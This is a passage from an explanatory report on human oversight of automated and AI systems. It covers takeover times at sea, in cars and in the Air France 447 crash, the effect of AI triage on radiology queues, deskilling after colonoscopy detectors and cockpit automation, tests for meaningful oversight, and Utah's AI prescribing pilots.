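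These participants were already at the controls, but on some proposed autonomous ships, a small crew would stay aboard without keeping a constant watch, and the system would call someone when it needed help. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues studied a similar situation on ordinary ships, in which a junior officer calls the master to the bridge. To the master, the ship has been running by itself until the call comes. The researchers surveyed 47 master mariners, 38 of whom had been called in an emergency, about 11 times each on average.

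The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Some gave much longer times, up to ten minutes. More experienced masters did not report being any faster. Asked about particular calls, they gave these averages:

| | Time to reach the bridge and regain the picture | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
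| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

So masters seem to respond about equally fast whether or not the call is unusually urgent. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge and find out how urgent the call is when they get there. On average there was time to spare, but the master may still have arrived too late on some calls. Masters most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful kind of call, even though they had probably handled such encounters many times. The researchers think this may be because junior officers call them too late.

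These are remembered estimates from a small group, and people are poor at recalling how long things took during an emergency. The estimates still give a rough idea of how much time a call system would have to allow. In the example of the two ships, a master who takes three minutes to be ready must get the call at least six minutes before the meeting, when the ships are 3 miles apart. A master who takes ten minutes must get it at least 13 minutes before, at 6.5 miles. A system designed around the average master would call a slower one too late, unless the ship could slow down by itself while it waited.

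The masters also rated how well they were briefed. Across 37 of the most stressful calls, they rated the officer's handover effective in 27 and ineffective in one, and the bridge's alarms and messages effective in 18 and ineffective in 11. An officer can explain that a tanker isn't answering the radio and seems to be turning, which an alarm usually can't do. On a ship with nobody on watch, the master would have only the alarms and messages when they arrived.

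### What takeover times in cars can and cannot tell us

Researchers have studied the same problem far more thoroughly in cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. They used "take-over" for both handovers and takeovers, and measured the time from an alert or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

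In experiments that compared conditions directly, drivers took 1.33 seconds longer to take over if they had been holding a device such as a phone, and about 1.4 seconds less if the alert made a sound instead of only appearing on a screen. They were one second faster the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably understate how long drivers take when surprised for the first time.

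*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also found that alerts were associated with shorter take-over times. The larger review found that drivers took longer when other vehicles were around, but the smaller one found that heavier traffic was associated with shorter times. Traffic gives a driver more to look at but can also make a quick response seem more urgent, so its effect may depend on the situation.

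Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Someone with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The 19.79-second average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that those drivers needed 20 seconds. A two-second response in an emergency doesn't prove that two seconds is enough, because hurried drivers sometimes brake or swerve dangerously.

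The average is a poor guide to safety. If drivers typically take three seconds to react but one in a hundred takes ten, a seven-second budget is more than enough for most drivers but too short for that one. The reported averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. For these reasons, the researchers decline to say what time budget would be safe.

The car figures apply only partly to ships and hospitals. A driver is already in the seat and can often see the hazard, and the measured time ends when the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal, whether or not they understand what is happening. The masters' three minutes include getting to the bridge and working out the situation. The effects of practice and a clear alert seem more likely than the driver response times to apply elsewhere.

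### Air France 447: a handover without an explanation

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had recently left two co-pilots in charge and gone to rest. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The automation detected inconsistent speed readings and returned control to the pilots. The aircraft crashed into the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard.

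The times below come from the 2012 final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic control of thrust. The pilot flying takes the controls and raises the nose. |
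| 02:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:18 to 02:10:25 | The other pilot reads out messages from the aircraft's monitoring system. |
| 02:10:50 | The other pilot starts calling the captain. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. |
| about 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
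| 02:14:28 | The recordings end. |

The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but the monitoring screen never showed why. It listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the list kept changing. Airlines train pilots to read these messages once they have the aircraft under control, because the messages normally help to identify the fault. The pilot who was not flying searched them for the cause, and the BEA concluded that this took time and attention away from the flight path. The aircraft was climbing steeply by then, and the pilot reading the messages had not yet noticed.

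The crew's instruments also contradicted each other. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display, shows the pilot which way to steer. The bars had disappeared when the speed readings failed, but they came back by themselves just as the long stall warning began, directing the pilot to raise the nose slightly. The investigators thought the pilot flying had probably tried to follow them, but couldn't be sure because neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew switches the flight director off for this reason, but nobody called for that procedure.

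When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight and needed only small corrections. The pilot's large nose-up movements traded speed for height, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly normally. The time available to the crew depended on the pilot's actions, and the pilot's first reaction used up much of it. By the measure used in the car studies, this was an excellent takeover because the pilot responded almost immediately.

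The captain came back 97 seconds after the handover. He had missed everything that led up to the stall, and the co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. Like the commanding officer of the *Manawanui*, he had to start from a mistaken or incomplete account and had almost no time to question it. The investigators judged that by about 02:12, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

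Delay is only part of the explanation. As far as the recordings show, nobody recognised the stall, so extra time would have helped only if the crew had used it to find the cause. The stall warning also discouraged the right action. It had stopped at about the moment the captain returned, because the speed readings had become invalid again. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as though lowering the nose had caused the problem.

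The automation on this aircraft followed rules that engineers had written. If a machine-learned system handed back control without giving a reason, its operator would also have to search for the cause, possibly without a manual that explained it.

### Urgent scans further back in the queue

In radiology, deference can delay a decision even without a sudden emergency. Radiologists traditionally read scans in the order they arrive. Triage software examines each new scan and moves those with signs of an urgent condition to the front of the list. A radiologist who follows the new order is deferring to the software about the scans it didn't flag as well as the ones it did.

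Suppose a scan that shows bleeding in the brain is fifth in line and each scan takes six minutes to read, so the wait is 24 minutes. The software misses the bleed, and while the scan waits, four flagged scans arrive and go ahead of it. The wait is now 48 minutes, even if the radiologist works as fast as ever and spots the bleed immediately on opening the scan.

To find out how often this matters, we have to set the missed patients against those whom the software moves forward. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, did this with the mathematics of waiting lines. For patients who have the disease,

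average wait = sensitivity × wait for flagged scans + (1 − sensitivity) × wait for unflagged scans

They took typical figures from 82 FDA-cleared triage products, which had an average sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 89%. They assumed that one patient in ten has the disease, that a scan takes ten minutes on average, and that the radiologist sets aside whatever they are reading when a flagged scan arrives.

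On these assumptions, if a single radiologist is busy 80% of the time, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 40 minutes without the software. With it, flagged scans wait about 2 minutes and unflagged ones about 49. The average wait for patients with the disease falls to about 4 minutes. Nineteen out of twenty of them wait 38 minutes less, and the one the software misses waits nine minutes longer. The doubled wait in the brain bleed example therefore came from an unlucky run of flagged scans, and a missed patient should usually expect a smaller delay.

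Thompson and colleagues estimate that triage saves an average of about an hour in a clinic this busy, which seems too high if patients waited only 40 minutes to begin with. Their main finding, that triage saves much more time in a busy clinic than in a quiet one, does not depend on the one-hour estimate. They estimate a saving of about two minutes in a quiet clinic because there is hardly any queue.

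An average loss of nine minutes can include some very long waits. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays using the working patterns of a Hamburg hospital. The software looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency. The most urgent was pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The table shows how long patients with a pneumothorax waited for a report.

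| Order of reading | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 minutes | 890 minutes |
| Sorted, fewer false alarms | 35.6 minutes | 1,178 minutes |
| Sorted, fewer misses | 36.7 minutes | 1,293 minutes |
| Sorted, with a limit on waiting | 38.5 minutes | 979 minutes |
| Sorted by a perfect classifier | 30.3 minutes | 320 minutes |

Sorting the scans more than halved the average wait but lengthened the longest wait by nearly five hours. Setting the software to miss fewer cases did not shorten this, probably because the more sensitive setting also raised more false alarms, which put more scans ahead of the few patients it still missed. A rule that moved any scan to the front once it had waited a certain time did shorten the longest wait. The rule added only about three minutes to the average, and it works without anyone knowing which scans the software has missed.

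The longest wait is that of one patient among tens of thousands of simulated patients with a pneumothorax, so it is weak evidence of how many waited dangerously long. The share who waited more than, say, four hours would have been more informative.

Hospital records suggest that AI triage speeds up reports, at least where there is a queue. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared scans at one US academic hospital before and after it installed software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. During working hours, the average time to a first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived less often, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be chance. The pattern fits well with a queueing model that had predicted savings of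 about 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at nights and weekends.

The longest waits for a report also fell after the hospital installed the software. During working hours, 2.5% of patients with a clot had waited more than 425 minutes. Afterwards, 2.5% waited more than 199 minutes. The software's reported sensitivity is about 91%, so it should have missed roughly one clot in eleven, and many of the slowest reports were probably for those patients. If missed patients had often waited many hours at the back of the queue, the cutoff for the slowest 2.5% should have risen.

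The study covers only one hospital, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The second period included the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers also had to discard nearly a third of the scans because, according to the recorded times, the report was finished before the scan.

Thompson and colleagues summarise earlier studies of lung clots, which found changes ranging from unmeasurable to dramatic. In the most striking study, the typical time to report an unsuspected clot fell from 7,772 minutes, over five days, to 148. Such clots turn up on scans ordered for other reasons, which may have a low priority, so sorting them by urgency can save far more time.

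Faster reports help patients only if someone acts on them sooner. There is some evidence that this happens with strokes caused by a blocked artery. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026), a review, describes a study in which triage software was associated with notifying the stroke team 22 minutes sooner. The time from the patient's arrival to the puncture of an artery, the first step in removing the clot, was 23 minutes shorter, so the earlier notification seems to have led to earlier treatment. The review also reports that at one hospital the typical time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19.

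Without AI, scans and samples can also be read in the wrong order. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026) describes a test of triage software on 848 stomach biopsies from the Welsh health service. Doctors had marked six cancers as routine, and the typical wait for a routine report was as long as 26 working days at one site. In a simulated worklist, the software moved all six to the front, along with the 34 cancers already marked urgent, and raised 23 false cancer alerts. But 40 cancers are too few to show that the software never misses one. Software that missed one cancer in twenty on average would still catch all 40 in about 13% of such tests.

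## Losing the skill needed to overrule the tool

An operator who has enough time to overrule a tool still needs the skill to see that it is wrong. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool performs or supports the task. In the formula for team accuracy, it lowers *d*, the operator's chance of correcting wrong advice. In the earlier example, the tool is right 90% of the time and the operator overturns 2% of its correct advice. If *d* falls from 40% to 20%, the operator makes half as many useful corrections, but team accuracy drops only from 92.2% to 90.2%. An improvement in the tool could easily hide that drop from a hospital that tracks overall accuracy.

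### How the ability fades

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, or polyps, while slowly withdrawing it. AI detectors draw a box on the camera's video around anything that looks like a polyp. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in medicine, summarises the usual account, in which such help weakens a skill by giving clinicians fewer chances to repeat the task, correct themselves and consolidate what they have learned.

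A polyp detector could build an endoscopist's skill as well as erode it, depending on when it draws a box around a suspected polyp. Endoscopists who see the box before finishing their own search never find out whether they would have spotted the polyp. If the box appears after they have looked and moved on, it shows them something they missed, which they would seldom learn when working alone.

Using an AI detector may also change how people look at video. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when a detector was on. This shows a change during use but doesn't establish whether the change persists when the detector is off.

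Poor performance without a tool doesn't prove that someone has lost a skill. An endoscopist used to the tool's help may be searching less hard and could improve immediately by trying harder, whereas a lost skill takes practice to recover. A trainee who has always had the tool may never have acquired the skill, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* calls "upskilling inhibition". Comparing these trainees' performance with their own past performance won't reveal this, because they were no better before.

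Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure effort separately, although their main task was arithmetic with fractions. Participants worked on 12 problems, some of them using an AI assistant that had the answers, and then everyone attempted three more without it. They could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

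This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that test by copying the AI. A second experiment with 585 people used an unaided test at the start instead. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the unaided group 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be chance. Even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the gap. People are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The rest of the gap may be due to carelessness or a lack of practice, since the unaided group had just worked through 11 problems without the AI.

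### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence from real work. Four Polish centres introduced a polyp detector at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the detector turned on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice.

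The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer. They compared the rate for about three months before the detector arrived with the rate for about three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the arrival to give the doctors time to get used to the detector.

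| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, detector off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, detector on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The main result is the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Both figures are for examinations without AI, a point some press reports got wrong. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a review, Sánchez looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI and found only this study.

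In the last two rows, detection was about three points higher with AI than without it, but detection with AI was still three points lower than before the detector arrived. Either difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the unaided group have grown used to having help. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

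### Other explanations for the fall

The study compared different patients at different times. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas. It was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. They also had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations.

On 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection through haste or fatigue. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations,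 and many of the extra ones presumably took time previously used for screening, so the doctors may not have been much busier. The suspension gives more reason to suspect a change in the patients than a heavier workload.

A change in patients would also help explain why detection was no better with AI than before its introduction. But another possible explanation is that endoscopists had got into the habit of searching less carefully, even with the detector on. That should have reduced the average number of adenomas found in patients who had at least one, but this stayed at 1.9. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall, so it only slightly favours a change in patients.

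Detection fell at all four centres. The largest drop, 12 percentage points from 39.7%, was at the centre that had started highest. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* interprets this as a sign that the best performers are at greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean. A centre with an exceptionally high rate over three months has probably had some luck, so its rate will tend to fall afterwards even if nothing else changes. This could explain why the drop varied between centres, but it doesn't readily explain why the average fell.

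Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. This seems right, since Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. The study had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were searching faster. The distinction matters to a hospital, because doctors who have stopped trying hard don't need retraining, though it makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed.

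In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of the job. With a detector watching for polyps, an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. This may well be true in general, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

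The study covered only one detector, but this is a less persuasive objection. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the detector performs about as well as similar products, and nothing about it seems unusually likely to make doctors dependent.

The growths that doctors missed may have been among the less dangerous ones, since large growths are easier to see. In examinations without AI, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change after the detector was introduced, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But 14 cancers are too few to show that patients were not harmed.

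### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without an AI detector, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

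| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The detector helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed measurably better or worse once it was removed than before they had used it. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss, but the experienced group's detection rate could plausibly have fallen to about 23%, risen to about 31%, or ended up anywhere in between. The study could therefore have missed a loss almost as big as the Polish one.

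The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the detector while it was on. If they paid it little attention, they had less chance to become dependent on it. Because the study excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, it would have missed any decline in finding them. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and the average dates of their first and last phases were nearly a year and a half apart, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

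Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using the tool, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI did not decline at a Japanese hospital with detectors in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study covered three years and 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived got better, though over three years they could have improved for other reasons. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included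 developers of the detector. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy (2026)* draws a different warning from the Japanese data, suggesting that detectors distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. But a few extra boxes on the screen seem unlikely to make experienced doctors overlook half of all cancers. The patients in the two sets of rooms may have differed in ways the matching missed, which would also weaken the reassuring result.

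A hospital that always has its detector on may still benefit overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a US study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in which AI raised detection among endoscopists of every skill level. Any loss of unaided skill matters when the detector is unavailable or misses something. None of these studies reports how often endoscopists found growths that the AI had missed, so they provide only indirect evidence about overruling it.

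### What airline pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer, though with older automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two said they ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director.

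The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. When they arrived at an airport without either aid, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed their altitude by more than 300 feet on five. With the autopilot, they missed it by that much once, and the researchers could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does. In one test, they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores and follows the route. They had to keep track of the aircraft's position and remember what came next, and none had practised this recently. They missed their altitude on five of 32 assignments, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet when flying by hand along a programmed route. Errors that large seem more likely to come from forgetting a step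 than from imprecise flying. The pilots also had difficulty recognising instrument failures when the researchers disabled the warnings.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7% of the time when they flew without autopilot or flight director. Performance on the mental tasks was linked to how often a pilot's mind wandered while automation was on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, although this link can't show which causes which.

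The study tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation, so it can't show how much ability these pilots had lost. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained, stopped flying for four months and were tested again. Their hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, as had other mental skills.

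Bainbridge's main example of fading skill was an operator's smooth handling of the controls, but these results suggest that mental skills fade sooner. This is worrying because AI decision aids take over some of the thinking but not the manual work. It is less worrying where physicians still make many diagnoses unaided, because they keep getting practice.

US recency rules, as Casner and colleagues described them in 2014, reflect the same difference. Pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to fly by instruments, which demands more thought. These limits do little to maintain the skills of an airline pilot who flies every week while a computer navigates. Many airlines allowed pilots to switch off the automation occasionally for practice but did not require it, and few of the pilots in the simulator had made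 full use of the option.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, about two-thirds rejected at least one use, and participants were concerned that people would lose knowledge and abilities. The survey measured opinions, not flying skill. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards AI requirements for specific areas of aviation. Those requirements could address practice without AI.

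### Junior officers and other learners

The evidence on whether AI deskills ships' crews is mostly opinion. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students. One feared "overdependence and loss of skill", another worried that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves, and a third thought the AI assistant would give young officers confidence. About half of the respondents who reported their sea time had more than six years of it, so they know the work well. But the survey did not test anyone's ability to judge traffic, with or without the assistant.

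To find out, a shipping company could run the same simulated encounters, with the assistant off, for officers who trained with it and officers who trained without it. The colonoscopy studies can't answer the question for medicine either, because even the inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 examinations before the study began and so had learned the basics without the detector.

The closest evidence comes from schools. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students through the work partly prevented the harm. Judging ships' movements is a very different skill from mathematics, but in both cases a learner who is given the answer doesn't practise working it out.

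## What it takes for a human to be meaningfully in the loop

Human oversight is an arrangement in which a person can understand, check and override an automated system. Companies often describe it as having "a human in the loop", but that phrase also covers anyone who has to press an approve button. Even an operator with all the skill needed to overrule a tool may never get to use it, for example because the employer allows 90 seconds for a check that takes four minutes. To tell whether the person in the loop makes a difference, we need conditions that an arrangement can fail to meet.

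### Five conditions and how to test them

Oversight is meaningful only if operators have enough time, the right information, the competence to judge, the authority to override the AI tool, and no reason to fear a penalty for doing so. An organisation can test each of these conditions before it relies on their oversight.

| Condition | Test | The arrangement fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Trigger unannounced alerts in a simulator and time the operators' responses | Too many operators exceed the time budget, counting the slow ones |
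| The right information | Give an expert unlimited time, the operator's screens and sources, and a case the tool has got wrong | The expert cannot find the error |
| The competence to judge | Give operators a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs, with ample time and information | Their mistaken overrulings do more harm than their corrections do good |
| The authority to override | Have the operator override the system in a drill without asking anyone | The system does not respond, or a supervisor has to agree first |
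| No penalty for using it | Compare what happens to operators after reasonable overrides and after approvals | Overriding costs them more in pay, workload or reputation |

The tests for information and competence are separate because the remedies differ. If an expert could not find the error from the operator's screens, training the operator will not help. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, had the right information in their Loran-C receiver but did not use it. Operators also need controls that let them exercise their formal authority. The *Manawanui*'s watch officer had the authority to turn the ship, but the thrusters did not respond to the levers while the autopilot was on.

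The last condition still allows an employer to question an override. Suppose an officer sees a 30% chance that a proposed turn will cause a collision, and slowing down instead would add ten minutes. Slowing down is clearly right, even though the turn would be safe seven times out of ten. An employer who marks officers down for every needless override would punish the officer seven times for every three collisions avoided. A fair employer would judge whether the override was reasonable given what the officer knew.

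### One officer, three ships

An officer who supervises three self-navigating cargo ships from a control centre ashore may run short of time. Participants in Veitch and colleagues' study did worse with three ships than with one.

Testing one ship at a time would understate the problem. Suppose each of the three ships needs the officer twice an hour, at random moments, for five minutes. While the officer is busy with one ship, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the other two will call. If the officer has only 60 seconds to respond to that second call, they will usually be too late unless they abandon the first ship. Calls will overlap more often if all three ships are in the same busy strait. The company could stagger the voyages so that only one ship at a time is in confined waters, or keep another officer on call.

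The officer's information and authority both depend on the data link. If it drops, the officer can neither see nor control the ship, so the ship needs a safe automatic response, such as slowing down. Trained navigators did no better overall than gamers in Veitch and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a seagoing certificate is not enough to show competence at this job. Taking control of one ship also means neglecting two others, so every override has a downside even if the employer never complains.

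### One physician, forty drafts an hour

Suppose a physician approves AI-drafted letters that tell patients what their test results mean and whether to change their medication. The quota is 40 letters an hour, which allows 90 seconds for each. Reading a letter takes one minute, and checking it against the patient's record takes another three.

Reading all 40 letters takes 40 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes, enough to check six letters against the record. If the physician picks those six at random, about 85% of the errors that only the record would reveal will go out with the physician's approval. The arrangement fails the time condition by a wide margin, although it may meet the conditions for information, competence and formal authority. The record is one click away, the physician knows how to read it, and nobody forbids changes to the letters.

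The quota also penalizes the physician for rewriting letters. If rewriting a bad letter takes five minutes, each rewrite uses up the time allowed for more than three others. The physician can learn that approving is easier even if no manager reprimands anyone. Lowering the quota would help more, but a hospital that wants to keep it could direct the six checks to letters that change a drug or a dose, where an error would do the most harm.

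### The Utah prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

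Only the first stage puts a human in the loop for each decision. How much the physician contributes depends partly on how long they spend, which we can roughly estimate from the price. If a physician costs $150 an hour, $4.99 pays for about two minutes. That may be enough for mild acne if the photographs are clear. But if the physician sees only what the app has collected, they cannot correct for something the patient left out, such as a pregnancy.

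Once the system issues prescriptions by itself, the physician can no longer stop one and can only tell the patient to stop using the cream. That may be good enough for acne creams, which mostly do harm slowly and reversibly, so a correction a day later usually still helps. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners. The pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne, and the system can choose only from preapproved treatments. By the third stage, these limits probably protect patients more than the physicians do, because most prescriptions will never reach a reviewer.

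The weekly sample is better described as quality control than as oversight of individual decisions. Like the earlier stages, it can show how often the system errs, but less reliably when few prescriptions are reviewed. If 1% of prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no serious errors. Over 500 prescriptions, the chance of reviewers reporting none falls below 1% if they recognise every error, but is 13% if they recognise only 40%.

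Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy if the clinicians saw the recommendation before deciding for themselves, because deference also produces agreement.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how the method of review can make a system look better. Doctronic's AI has handled renewals of existing prescriptions there since January 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew in the first five months. When a physician did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second physician reviewed that request. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

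The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because if only refusals get a second opinion, the review can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Some of the approvals might also have been overturned on review. The procedure also bears on the penalty condition, since refusing means having a colleague judge the decision and approving does not. This is a mild penalty, and reviewing a random sample of approvals in the same way would remove the imbalance.

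The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and strongly recommended suspending the programme at once. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill.

### "A human can override it, therefore it is safe"

The department's reply relies on a common argument, though in a cautious form, since physicians were reviewing every case at the time. In its general form, the argument is that a system is safe because a human can override it. For that to follow, all of these have to be true:

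- when the system is about to do harm, the human notices in time;
- the human then chooses something better;
- the human is willing to act on that choice;
- the system responds;
- needless overrides do not cause comparable harm;
- the errors that still get through are rare and mild enough to accept.

Most of these requirements have failed in cases already described. Taib and colleagues' readers overlooked many cancers that the software had missed, the pilot of Air France 447 took control at once but chose the wrong action, and the *Manawanui*'s thrusters did not respond. In the Norwegian bridge experiment, two officers created a new danger by taking over unnecessarily. Willingness is harder to measure, but the physician with 40 letters has an obvious reason to let a doubtful one pass.

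These weaknesses compound. Suppose the human notices a harmful error in time in 80% of cases, chooses well in 90% of those, acts in 90% of those, and gets a response in 99% of those. Multiplying these figures shows that the human stops about 64% of harmful errors and misses the other 36%. If the system makes a harmful error in one case in 100, 36 errors get through in every 10,000 cases. If it makes one in a million, fewer than four get through in every ten million. Only the second system is likely to be acceptable, even though the human performs equally well in both. Safety therefore depends heavily on how often the system errs and how badly, and people can't judge either from the fact that a human can override it.

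The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a system is safer with a human who can override it than without one, as long as the overrides do more good than harm. But a company or regulator may accept a worse system because a human is there.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

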